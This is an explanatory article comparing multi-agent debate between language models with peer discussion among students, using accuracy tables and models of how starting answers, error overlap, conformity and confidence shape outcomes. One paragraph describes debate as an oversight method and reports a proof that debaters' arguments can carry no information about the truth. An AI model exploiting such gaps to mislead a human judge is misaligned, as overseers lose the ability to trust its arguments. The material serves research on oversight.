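# When discussion between AI models corrects errors and when it spreads them

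## Peer discussion in classrooms and between language models

Multi-agent debate is a way of getting one answer from several language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models, often copies of a single one, answer a question separately, read one another's answers and answer again. Physics teachers have used much the same method with students since the early 1990s, and some have recorded students' answers before and after discussion. In both settings, discussion can either correct mistakes or spread them.

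*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the procedure with a word problem about counting the gems in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model calculated that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answered 595. A second copy missed that the number of rubies could be calculated from the number of diamonds, tried several values and answered 225.

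Then each read the other's solution. The first copy stayed at 595. The second now had 140 rubies, but it miscounted the emeralds and arrived at 560. It settled on 595 only after another exchange. Its last reply repeats its partner's figures without any working, so a reader cannot tell whether it had found its mistake or just gone along. If the first copy had given way instead, the two would have agreed just as firmly on 225. Whether discussion leads to the right or wrong answer depends a good deal on who was right beforehand, which researchers can record.

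### Peer instruction

Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, introduced peer instruction into his lectures in 1991. *Peer Instruction* (Crouch and Mazur, 2001) describes the cycle. The instructor lectures briefly on one point and then poses a conceptual question. Students spend one or two minutes answering alone and report their answers. They then talk with their neighbours for two to four minutes, and the instructor urges them to convince each other by explaining their reasoning. The class votes again, and the instructor explains the answer. The whole round takes about 15 minutes, more than half of it lecture, according to PhysPort, a website on physics teaching. Students get credit for taking part, but their answers aren't graded, so they gain no credit by copying a neighbour.

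The questions, which Mazur calls ConcepTests, test whether a student has understood an idea and need little or no calculation. The wrong options should be ones that a student with a common misunderstanding would pick. In an earlier article also called *Peer Instruction*, Mazur (1997) gives the example of a locomotive pulling a row of wagons. Students must explain why the train moves even though, by Newton's third law, the wagons pull back on the locomotive exactly as hard as it pulls on them. One tempting wrong answer is that the locomotive pulls slightly harder than the wagons do. The train moves because the ground pushes the locomotive forward with a large frictional force, while friction on the wagons is small. Before discussion, 74% of the class chose the right explanation and 14% chose the tempting one; afterwards, 86% and 7% did.

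A wrong answer to such a question usually comes from a misunderstanding rather than a random slip. Several students may share that misunderstanding, and each can defend it with an argument that sounds reasonable.

### Debate between copies of a model

The protocol of Du and colleagues, which first circulated as a preprint in 2023, runs as follows.

1. Each copy receives the same question and writes a solution without seeing the others.
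2. A program pastes the other copies' full responses, reasoning included, into each copy's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. Each copy writes a new response. The exchange can repeat for as many rounds as the researchers like.
4. If the copies still disagree at the end, the most common answer wins.

The standard set-up had three copies and two rounds, counting the independent answers as the first. Nobody told the copies to take opposite sides, so "debate" is a slightly misleading name. The researchers compared it with four procedures that used less or similar computation, on arithmetic expressions, grade-school word problems and multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

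| Method | Arithmetic | Word problems | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy, one answer | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| One copy that rechecks its answer | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| Majority of six independent answers | 75.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 |
| Several copies that each recheck alone | 76.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Debate, three copies, two rounds | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |

These results are dated, since they come from a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and each task had only a hundred questions. Debate led the vote by four to seven points, with standard errors of about two to six points, so the result on any single task is weak evidence. The evidence is best for the word problems, because Du and colleagues drew two further samples of them. Over all three samples, debate got 250 of 300 questions right and the vote got 233, so debate probably had a real advantage for that model on that task. GPT-4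 also did better with debate than with a vote, by 4 points on exam questions and 11 on harder mathematics.

In one of the smaller experiments, the copies saw only each other's final answers, without the reasoning. Accuracy on the exam questions fell from 71.1% to 63.0%, about what one copy managed alone, so at least here most of the gain from debate came from sharing the reasoning. Another small experiment measured agreement after debate. The rate of consensus was 89% on the exam questions and 96% on a chess task in which the model had to name a legal move. Accuracy on the chess task was 45%, better than the 36% from a vote, but many of the moves the copies agreed on must have been illegal.

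### Other kinds of discussion

Du and colleagues built a system for joint answering, in which every member works on the same question and the group gives one answer. In mutual critique, the main job is to find faults. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) have two models debate whether another model's response contains a mistake. In the version they recommend, each debater supplies evidence the other has missed, concedes what the other has right and looks for weaknesses in its own case, and a judge then rules on the transcript. The two kinds of discussion overlap, since members of an answering group also have to find faults in what they read.

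Debate with assigned sides is meant to help people supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check unaided. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that such systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, calls this debate for oversight and separates it from debate for answer generation. One debater may have to defend a false answer, and the debate succeeds if the judge reaches the right verdict, whether or not the debaters agree. Qian reports that it has helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, and less reliably elsewhere. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case the incentive to win does not guarantee that the judge learns anything from the debate, because there is always an equilibrium in which the arguments carry no information about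 the truth.

### Starting states and changes of answer

A pair can begin a discussion with both members right, one right and one wrong (a split pair), or both wrong. Physics-education researchers call it construction when a split pair ends with the correct answer, and co-construction when a group ends with the correct answer although no member had it alone. Ghimire and Singh (2025), in *How often does unguided peer interaction lead to correct response consensus?*, express both as rates.

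$$\text{construction rate}=\frac{\text{split pairs that ended right}}{\text{all split pairs}}$$

$$\text{co-construction rate}=\frac{\text{both-wrong pairs that ended right}}{\text{all both-wrong pairs}}$$

Each rate's denominator counts only the pairs that began in the relevant state. A class can therefore have a high co-construction rate but gain almost nothing from it if hardly any pairs begin with both students wrong.

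Ghimire and Singh's pairs filled in one answer sheet together. In most model experiments, each member gives its own final answer, so researchers can track each member's changes. A correction is a change from a wrong answer to the right one, and a corruption is a change from the right answer to a wrong one. Anyone deciding whether to trust the procedure would want to know how many of each occurred, but the change in average accuracy shows only the difference between them. For example, if 60 of 100 individual answers are right before discussion and 70 are right afterwards, there could have been ten corrections and no corruptions, or thirty corrections and twenty corruptions.

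Co-construction does occur between models. Du and colleagues show two copies of a model working out 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18. Alone, the copies got 269 and 369, but after reading each other's working, both reached the correct answer, 275. Du and colleagues report many such cases but do not count them, and the few examples they print cannot show how often a group that starts out wrong recovers.

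Error correlation is the degree to which a group's members are wrong on the same questions. Giving the same wrong answer is a stronger form of overlap, since two members can miss a question in different ways. Wrong unanimity occurs when every member gives the same incorrect answer. The number of effective independent voters is the number of independent voters whose majority would be as reliable as that of the actual, correlated group. For example, three copies that always succeed and fail together count as one voter. Conformity is changing an answer because others hold a different one, whatever the quality of their reasons. It produces corrections when the others are right and corruptions when they are wrong, so a rise in accuracy does not rule it out.

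### What a debate has to beat

A debate between copies of a model has an easy advantage over one model answering alone because it produces more responses. Three copies debating over two rounds write six responses, and six attempts at a question are more useful than one even if no copy reads another's. Comparing the debate with a majority vote, which takes the most common of several independent answers, controls for this. Du and colleagues had six copies vote to match the number of responses in their debate. If a vote does as well as a debate, the exchange of arguments has added nothing.

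Even when a debate is compared with a vote, its effect could come from members answering the same question more than once, since, as Qian notes, merely repeating a question can change a model's answer. A reflection control tests this by having the same models reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) send each copy the message it would have received in the debate, with the other copies' responses cut out. Any difference between the debate and this control comes from the other members. The rechecking copies in Du and colleagues' table come close to this control, but their prompts asked them to verify or double-check an answer and the debate prompts did not.

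Debate's measured advantage can depend heavily on what it is compared with. On Du and colleagues' exam questions, debate led by 13 points over one copy that rechecked its answer, by 7 over one copy that answered once, and by 4 over the vote. The first lead was larger than the second because rechecking made the single copy worse. Reporting only the 13-point lead would be accurate but badly misleading. Later work has used stricter controls, and the lead over a vote has mostly shrunk. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, it was about one point at best.

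Classroom researchers faced the same difficulty, because students have also had longer to think by the time they vote again. In *When Talking Is Better Than Staying Quiet* (2009), Lasry, Charles and colleagues gave nine questions to three sections of a college physics course, 86 students in all. Between the two votes on each question, one section discussed it for about a minute, while the other two alternated between reflecting in silence and looking at science cartoons. The share of correct answers rose by 21.0 points after discussion, 9.7 after reflection and 3.4 after the cartoons. Silent reflection therefore produced nearly half the gain seen after discussion. The remaining 11 points are a fair estimate of what talking to neighbours added, though the study was small and only one section discussed the questions.

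### Where the classroom comparison breaks down

Teachers care about the second vote mainly as a sign of whether students understand the idea and will still understand it later. Smith (2009), in *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions*, tested this in a genetics course by following the discussion with a new question on the same concept, which students answered alone. A student who had only copied a neighbour's choice would gain little on the new question. Smith concluded that discussion improved understanding, even in groups where nobody had been right at first. At the end of the semester, Crouch and Mazur set questions that applied the same ideas to a new physical situation. About as many students could answer and explain them as had been right just after the discussions, although the rest of the course must have helped too. Singh (2016), in *Impact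 of peer interaction on conceptual test performance*, retested students individually after two weeks.

Model studies usually score only the answer, so a copy that adopts the right answer for no good reason scores the same as one that has found its error. Debate also leaves the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, unchanged. The comparable classroom figures are therefore those for the vote or joint answer right after discussion. Later classroom tests measure lasting learning, which most debates between models are not designed to produce.

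Students also differ from one another far more than copies of one model do. Two neighbours in a lecture hall have had different teachers and remember different parts of the reading, so when they disagree, one may well know something the other does not. Copies of a model share everything they learned in training, and in the basic protocol they also receive the same prompt. Their answers differ because the program picks each word partly at random. Du and colleagues found that copies tended to disagree where the model was uncertain. They also found it very hard to persuade a copy to change an answer that every copy had given, but a shared answer is not guaranteed to be right.

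A group of different models is closer to a classroom in this respect. Chen and colleagues compared six models at spotting mistakes in another model's work. They calculated that if a pair got every item right that either member had got right alone, it would make between 18% and 77% fewer errors than its better member, depending on the models and the task.

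## How the starting answers limit what discussion can add

In a study published in the *American Journal of Physics* in 2005, Singh tested 148 introductory physics students alone and then in pairs, which makes it possible to trace each pair's gain back to its members' starting answers. The students had already covered electricity and magnetism when they took a standard test on it, with 32 multiple-choice questions and five options for each. They worked alone for 50 minutes and handed in their answers. After a short break, they chose partners, and the 74 pairs spent another 50 minutes on the same questions. The instructor gave no help, and nobody learned between the two rounds which answers were right. The students had reason to try, because the test counted as a quiz and an exam on the same material was coming up.

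In the table, a case is one pair answering one question.

| Before discussion | Share of cases | Pair then right | Pair then wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both wrong | 24% | 29% | 71% |
| One right, one wrong | 40% | 78% | 22% |
| Both right | 36% | 100% | 0% |

The 100% is rounded, but when both students started with the right answer, the pair almost never changed it. Overall, students were right 56% of the time alone and 74% in pairs.

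### Where the gain came from

A group's accuracy is the sum, over the starting states, of how often each state occurs times how often groups in that state end up right. For Singh's pairs:

$$0.36\times1.00+0.40\times0.78+0.24\times0.29\approx0.74$$

Both models started with the right answer in 36% of cases, so discussion could not improve accuracy there. In another 40%, one model was right and the other wrong, which put overall accuracy before discussion at 56% (36% plus half of 40%). After discussion, accuracy in these split pairs rose from 50% to 78%, adding about 11 points to the overall score. In the remaining 24%, both models started wrong, and accuracy rose from 0% to 29%, adding about 7 points.

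Most of the 18-point gain came from pairs adopting the answer of the one student who knew it, but more than a third came from co-construction. These proportions vary a lot with the difficulty of the question. On the last question, students had to work out the voltage in one coil from the changing current in another. Both partners were wrong in 58% of pairs and both right in only 5%. Accuracy rose from about 24% to 43%, and roughly 15 points of that gain came from pairs in which neither student had been right at first.

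Ghimire and Singh gave the same test to 42 first-year graduate students, who scored 77% alone and 91% in 20 groups. When only some members of a group had started out right, the group got the answer right 88% of the time. When nobody had, it did so 19% of the time, through co-construction. If groups that started out right stayed right, these four figures imply that about 34% of cases began split and only about 6% began with nobody right. On that estimate, co-construction accounts for about one point of the 14-point gain. Its rate was lower than among the introductory students, but it contributed little mainly because so few cases began with nobody right.

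In Singh's introductory course, at least one partner was right in 76% of cases, and the pairs scored 74%. This 2-point gap understates how often pairs lost a right answer that one partner had. They lost it in 22% of split cases, which lowered their score by 9 points. Co-construction, where a pair finds the right answer though neither partner had it, added 7 points. Without co-construction, the pairs would have scored 67%.

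### Practice, time and memory

To check whether the gain came from a second look at the questions, Singh had another 84 students take the test in pairs first and then alone. The pairs scored 71%, which is not significantly different from 74% and far above the 56% that students scored alone at their first attempt. Practice on the questions therefore cannot explain most of the gain. The main weakness is that the order depended on which side of the aisle students sat, so friends who sat together ended up in the same condition.

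An earlier report on half of the original pairs, *Effectiveness of group interaction on conceptual standardized test performance*, makes the same comparison using normalised gain. This is the share of the possible improvement that students achieved:

$$g=\frac{\text{later score}-\text{earlier score}}{100-\text{earlier score}}$$

Students in that sample scored 55% alone. Measured from that baseline, the gain was 0.39 for pairs whose members had already answered alone and 0.37 for pairs seeing the test for the first time.

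One partner could have done all the work on a joint answer sheet. Two weeks later, Singh gave everyone the test again, alone and without warning. The students who had worked alone and then in pairs averaged 74%, a gain of 0.41 over their first attempt. A control group of 178 students from two other courses took the test alone twice, two weeks apart, and rose from 57% to 63%, a gain of 0.14. The retest results make it unlikely that one partner did the work while the other learned nothing. Two more weeks of a similar course and one earlier look at the test produced a much smaller gain in the control group.

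Memory is harder to rule out, because the retest used the same questions and about 80% of the students' answers on it matched what their pair had written. The paired students had also seen the test twice before the retest, while the controls had seen it only once.

### When partners make the same mistakes

Singh's students could have scored the same 56% alone with more or fewer split pairs. If partners' errors were independent, 49% of cases would have been split, but the actual figure was 40%. If partners always succeeded and failed together, there would have been no split pairs. The next table shows what the pairs would then have scored. Only the row for Singh's actual pairs is data, and the other rows are illustrations. Singh's success rates of 78% for split pairs and 29% for pairs who were both wrong apply throughout, except that in the last row pairs who were both wrong never recover.

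| Overlap of errors | Both right | Split | Both wrong | Pair accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond chance | 31% | 49% | 19% | 75% |
| Singh's actual pairs | 36% | 40% | 24% | 74% |
| Complete | 56% | 0% | 44% | 69% |
| Complete, no co-construction | 56% | 0% | 44% | 56% |

In the first three rows, overlap lowers the score surprisingly little. Even at its worst, the loss is less than 7 points, because pairs whose members are both wrong still recover 29% of the time. Without co-construction, pairs with independent errors would score 70% and pairs with identical errors 56%, so the loss from overlap would double to 14 points. With complete overlap and no co-construction, discussion cannot add anything, however good the members are at recognising a right answer.

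Disagreement within a pair helps only if split pairs reach the right answer often enough. Suppose two pairs start with two right answers between them. If both right answers are in the same pair, that pair stays right and the other recovers 29% of the time, so the expected number of correct joint answers is 1.29. If each pair has one right answer, each succeeds 78% of the time, so the expected number is 1.56. Spreading out the right answers is better here, but it would be worse if split pairs succeeded less than about 65% of the time.

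These calculations probably overstate how well groups with overlapping errors do, since Singh's pairs recovered somewhat less often when both partners had picked the same wrong option. Some of the overlap in the real data also arises because everyone tends to miss the hard questions. The overlap was still modest, as the figures in Singh's table imply a correlation of about 0.19 between partners' errors. By comparison, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between three different language models on another kind of question.

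### Groups of three

In a group of three, a member with the right answer can face two who are wrong. The psychologist J. H. Davis proposed a general form of the sum above in 1973, and Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, use it to compare the biases of groups and individuals. They write it as

$$P=\pi D$$

Here π gives how often groups start with each mix of answers, and D gives the chance that a group starting with a given mix settles on each possible answer. Multiplying them gives P, the distribution of the groups' final answers. D includes every effect of the discussion, from persuasion to simple conformity.

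Kerr and colleagues describe several typical versions of D. Under proportionality, a faction's chance of winning equals its share of the group. Under majority rule, the larger faction always wins. Under "truth wins", one member with the right answer is enough. This is roughly what happens with simple mathematics problems, where that member can show the others why the answer is right. The table, again an illustration, applies these rules to three members who are each right 56% of the time and make independent errors. It assumes that a group with nobody right at the start never reaches the right answer.

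| Members right at the start | Share of groups | Proportionality | Majority | Truth wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 17.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 41.4% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| One | 32.5% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| None | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Group accuracy | | 56% | 59% | 91% |

The difference between 59% and 91% comes entirely from groups with a single correct member. Each 10-point increase in that member's chance of persuading the others raises accuracy across all groups by about 3 points. If the three members were always right or wrong together, no group would have just one correct member, and all three rules would give 56%.

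Majority rule also lowers accuracy when most individuals are wrong. When members are right 44% of the time, the groups' majority answers are right 41% of the time.

Language models seem closer to majority rule than to "truth wins", though how close depends on the model. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested them on logic puzzles. When the majority was wrong, Google's gemini-2.5-flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the smaller gemini-2.5-flash-lite. When the majority was right, over 97% of its members ended up right.

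### Better than what?

Singh's pairs clearly did better than their average member. Against other yardsticks, the same 74% looks more or less impressive.

| Yardstick | Score | Pairs' lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average member | 56% | +18 |
| Vote, with ties settled by a coin toss | 56% | +18 |
| Better partner on the whole test | about 64% | +10 |
| Oracle | 76% | −2 |

The oracle is an imaginary selector that picks the right answer whenever any member has it. The figure for the better partner is an estimate from the average scores Singh reports for each combination of strong, middling and weak students, and the true figure may be a little higher. A vote can't improve on a pair's answers, since the two members either agree or tie, so it is a demanding comparison only for groups of three or more.

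How much a pair outscored its better member depended on who worked together. In the earlier report, students from the top third of the class who were later paired with someone from the bottom third scored 71% alone, and those pairs scored 72%. Pairs of two top students went from 73% alone to 88% together. The sample had only 37 pairs, so there were few of each kind, but a weak partner seems to have added almost nothing to a strong one's score.

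Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams of models fell short of their best member by between 6.3% and 41.1%, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. They recommend comparing any such team with its best member. This comparison matters most to anyone who already knows which model is best.

A vote can beat the average member without any discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that if members answer independently and the right answer is even slightly more likely than any other, a large enough group will almost certainly vote for it. Discussion can undermine this. Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, model a person's chance of picking the right one of two answers as

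$$(1-w)\,I+w\,S(x)$$

where I is the person's accuracy alone, x is the share of others who chose the right answer and w is how much the person relies on them. The function S exaggerates the majority, so that in their simulations a 60% share pulls as strongly as 69%. When w is high enough, groups become nearly unanimous, some on the right answer and some on the wrong one.

Discussion can raise average accuracy while making the majority vote less accurate, as Frey and van de Rijt found in a 2021 experiment with people. Suppose eleven people answer independently and each is right 60% of the time. Their majority will be right 75% of the time. If, after discussion, 70% of such groups agree on the right answer and 30% on the wrong one, the average member's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but the majority's falls from 75% to 70%.

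Discussion sometimes does worse than both a vote and every model working alone. Kota had three models judge, from the same search results, whether 1,189 events on a prediction market had happened. The best model scored 82.4% alone, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence scored 83.4%. After discussion, accuracy was about 76%, lower than that of any model alone.

How often discussion appears to help also depends on how researchers score the answers. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, scored 100 groups of people who had discussed a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. A group counted as improved if its members' average score went up. 41% of groups improved when only the exact pair of correct cards earned credit, compared with 77% when partly correct selections earned partial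 credit. Neither figure measures how many groups beat their best member, which is a harder test.

An oracle, which picks the right answer whenever any model has given it, shows how much a group could gain by choosing better among the answers it already has. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three different models answer 1,754 questions and then debate them for two rounds. After the debate, the models still disagreed two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the lone model was right in 25.5% of those disagreements. A majority vote scored 74.3%, and an oracle would have scored 84.3%. Most of that ten-point gain may be unattainable, though. When He and colleagues asked another model, GPT-4o, to read the debates and decide whether to overrule the majority, it overruled correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times.

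The gap can be much larger in bigger groups. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of the same small model. In the worst case, at least one copy had the right answer 53.0% of the time, but the team chose it only 20.7% of the time. Some of their questions had four options, and ten random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 94% of the time. Part of an oracle's lead over a large group can therefore come from lucky guesses, which the other members would have no good reason to adopt.

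## One student right and one wrong: why the correct answer usually prevails

Singh's split pairs ended with the right answer 78% of the time, although nobody told them which partner had it. One possible reason is that people who are right tend to be more confident, so a pair that goes with the more confident partner will usually do well. Another is that a correct answer is easier to defend once both partners have to give reasons.

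These explanations predict different results when the partner with the wrong answer is more confident. If the pair goes with the more confident partner, it adopts the error, but it still has a good chance of choosing the right answer if it decides by comparing reasons.

### What students do when they disagree

In *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, Tullis and Goldstone (2020) tested both explanations on 208 students in six of their own psychology and educational-psychology classes. The classes answered 86 questions by peer instruction, and students rated their confidence from 1 to 10 before and after talking to a neighbour. Most questions asked them to apply an idea to a new case, such as identifying which of four behaviours is a fixed action pattern rather than a reflex. As in Mazur's lectures, students earned credit on almost all the questions just for taking part.

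Accuracy rose from 65% to 72%. When partners disagreed, 42% of the wrong answers became correct and 21% of the correct answers became wrong.

The 42% probably understates how often a right partner prevailed, because in some disagreeing pairs both students were wrong. About 14% of all responses came from right students whose partner disagreed, and about 21% from wrong students whose partner disagreed. Each of those right students faced one wrong student, so roughly a third of those wrong students had a partner who was also wrong. If none of that third found the right answer, about 61% of the wrong students with a right partner must have. The true figure presumably lies between 42% and 61%.

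To separate correctness from confidence, Tullis and Goldstone fitted a statistical model to the disagreements:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-0.18+0.22\,c_{\text{own}}-0.18\,c_{\text{partner}}+1.50\,r$$

Here p is the chance that a student keeps the original answer, each c is a confidence rating measured from the average, and r is 1 if the original answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each extra point of a student's own confidence multiplied the odds of keeping the answer by 1.25, and each extra point of the partner's confidence divided those odds by 1.19. Having the right answer multiplied the odds by 4.48. The model estimates that when both students had average confidence, they kept a wrong answer 46% of the time and a right one 79% of the time. A student with a wrong answer would have needed almost seven more points of confidence, on a ten-point scale, to be as likely to keep it as a student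 with a right answer.

Tullis and Goldstone also calculated how accurate the students would have been if they had followed two simple rules.

| What students do | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Keep their first answers | 65% |
| Always follow the more confident partner | 69% |
| What they actually did | 72% |
| Always take the right answer if either partner has it | 80% |

Confidence alone could therefore have produced four of the seven points. But when students disagreed, their final answers matched the more confident student's only 58% of the time. They kept their own answer in 66% of disagreements, and even when their partner was more confident, they switched only half the time. This tendency preserves wrong answers as well as right ones, which must be part of why they fell short of 80%.

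The evidence that reasons matter more than confidence is good but not conclusive. The lead of 72% over 69% is small, though statistically significant. A ten-point rating is a crude measure of confidence, so some of the apparent effect of being right could come from confidence that the ratings missed. A student may also find a mistake just by looking at the question again, as Lasry and colleagues' silent reflection group suggests.

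In the second round of ratings, students who switched from a wrong answer to the right one became more confident, while those who switched from the right answer to a wrong one became less confident. This difference is harder to explain by confidence alone, because there is no obvious reason for it if both groups simply deferred to a more confident partner.

### Switching rates for a whole class

Most classroom studies report how many students changed their answers without separating out the pairs in which one student was right and the other wrong. Tullis and Goldstone report that in Mazur's physics course at Harvard, 59% of wrong answers became right and 13% of right answers became wrong. They cite rates of 41% and 18% for another course, and 57% and 7% for a physiology course. The rates in their own classes were 28% and 5%, which were low partly because neighbours often agreed, even when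 they were wrong.

Crouch and Mazur report that 6% of answers changed from right to wrong. That appears to be a share of all answers, and the 13% a share of the answers that started out right, which would explain why the figures differ. Together they imply that about 46% of answers were right before discussion and 72% afterwards. On those figures, 44% of the final right answers came from students who had started out wrong, which fits Crouch and Mazur's statement that nearly half did. They also found that accuracy rose most when about half the class was right at the start, which is when random pairing produces the most pairs with one student right and one wrong.

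A gap between the two rates does not prove that discussion helped. Suppose 70% of a class is right, students pair up at random, and those who disagree with their partner adopt the partner's answer half the time. Wrong students usually meet right ones, so 35% of the wrong answers become right, while only 15% of the right answers become wrong. But equal numbers of answers change in each direction, so accuracy stays at 70%. At Harvard, by contrast, about 32 of every 100 answers went from wrong to right and only 6 went from right to wrong.

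### When one right member is enough

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied how this depends on the task. He placed tasks on a range between judgmental and intellective. Judgmental tasks, such as matters of taste, have no demonstrably correct answer. Intellective tasks, such as mathematics problems, have an answer that a person can prove within a system of ideas that the group shares. On clearly intellective tasks, groups follow the "truth wins" rule.

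Laughlin and Ellis set out in 1986 what makes an answer demonstrable. Among other things, the members who cannot solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it, and the member who has the solution must have the ability, motivation and time to show the others why it is correct.

On vocabulary or general-knowledge questions, a group member with the right answer often needs another member's agreement to persuade the group, a pattern Laughlin called "truth-supported wins". Someone who knows what an obscure word means can do little except insist on it, but a second person who remembers the same meaning provides real evidence. In a group of three, this amounts to majority rule. When a pair disagrees, the right partner has no such support, so the outcome depends on how convincing their explanation is.

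Groups can do very well when the task lets them check their ideas. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) describes a puzzle in which people work out which number each of ten letters stands for. They propose an equation in letters, see the answer in letters, then guess at the code and get feedback. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer trials than pairs did, and fewer than the best of the same number of people working alone.

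### Arguments without confidence

In conversation, people hear a partner's reasons and confidence at the same time. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, separated the two by putting the reasons on paper. They gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the student has to work out what the ball costs. Many people answer ten cents, but the right answer is five.

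After answering, each student read an argument that an earlier participant had given, with no sign of how sure that person was. In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and in 18 of these (45%) the student switched to it. In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one, and nobody switched. The arguments were so unequal because anyone can check the answer in a few seconds. A ball at five cents and a bat at $1.05 add up to $1.10 and differ by a dollar, whereas a ball at ten cents leaves $1.00 for the bat, which is only 90 cents more.

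A larger experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

In an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, 65 of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer to a puzzle (39%) changed their minds after reading a short argument for the right one, and 62 of those 65 could then explain it correctly. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle gave up their answer. Confidence did not predict who would change. Of those who started out wrong, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily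 be chance. The researchers then altered the puzzle so that the same argument was no longer valid. Only one of 26 people was persuaded by it, which suggests that readers in the main experiment were following the logic.

The result held when people talked face to face. Students at a Swiss university tried the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Eleven of the 22 groups in the analysis had at least one member who had understood it, and all eleven adopted the right answer. In five, one person persuaded others who had all agreed on the wrong answer. In four, no member with the right answer was the most confident in the group. These are small numbers, and Trouche and colleagues left out a group that had rejected a member's right answer on the grounds that widowed people might count as neither married nor unmarried. Still, the results are very different from what the confidence explanation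 predicts.

People need to hear the reasons as well as the answer. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when members could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

Mercier attributes such findings to a difference between producing arguments and evaluating them. When people disagree, they spend more of their effort evaluating, which leads to better results. A student who accepted a poor reason for an answer may therefore still recognise a better reason when someone else gives it.

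The student may even have known most of what was needed already. Wood, Galloway and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing learning during Peer Instruction dialogues*, recorded first-year physics students in Edinburgh and transcribed 25 of their conversations. They argue that students often get a question wrong because they have not thought to use something they know, and that a partner's remark can bring it to mind. If so, the partner with the correct answer may only need to point to the relevant idea. But Wood and colleagues also saw such reminders in groups that stayed wrong, so a reminder is not always enough.

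### Right, but unable to persuade

Confidence mattered more in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues describe one from 1997, in which Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs took the more confident partner's answer when it was right, but 7 of 12 pairs also took it when it was wrong.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers decide who was initially right. On a multiple-choice test, some people guess the right answer, so they have little confidence in it and no argument for it. If they give in to a more confident partner, confidence will seem to have mattered more than being right, although nobody argued for the right answer. Trouche and colleagues avoided this problem by counting people as right only when they could justify their answer. Their results therefore apply to people who know why they are right, and are much weaker evidence about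 the average student who ticked the right box.

People who understand the problem may also keep quiet. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, note that few studies had directly observed whether members with the right answer demonstrate their solutions to the others. According to Trouche and colleagues, Aramovich and Larson's experiment showed that members who alone had the right answer tended not to put it forward if they were unsure of it.

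On some questions, too, a sound explanation is not enough. Trouche and colleagues gave French ten- and eleven-year-olds three arithmetic problems, first alone and then in groups. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups where someone had the right answer adopted it. The third was about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, and only 8 of 13 groups adopted the right answer.

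The children who had it right could add up the payments correctly, but Trouche and colleagues suggest that they could not explain what was wrong with the other answer. Buying the stamp back for €80 after selling it for €70 looks like a loss of €10 that cancels the first gain. When the problem involved two different objects instead, the share of university students who made this mistake fell from 46% to 12%. So in a split pair, the student who is right may have to explain why the other answer is wrong as well as support the right one. Similarly, in Mazur's locomotive question, a student who says that the wagons pull back just as hard must also explain why the train moves.

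### When most people are sure of the wrong answer

Asher Koriat, a psychologist, found that people tend to be more confident in an answer when most others give it too. Most people are right on most questions, so confidence is usually a fair guide to who is right. But when the popular answer is wrong, the most confident people tend to be wrong. According to Tullis and Goldstone's summary of Koriat's 2015 study, discussion then makes the wrong answer more common and more firmly held.

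Suppose 30% of a class knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, everyone else thinks it is Sydney, and pairs who agree at the start never change their answer. With random pairing, 42% of pairs are split. If the student who says Sydney is more confident in 60% of those pairs, and the more confident partner always wins, accuracy falls from 30% to about 26%. If the right partner won 78% of the time, as in Singh's split pairs, accuracy would rise to about 42%. The fall is more plausible here, since the student who says Canberra has only a memory to offer.

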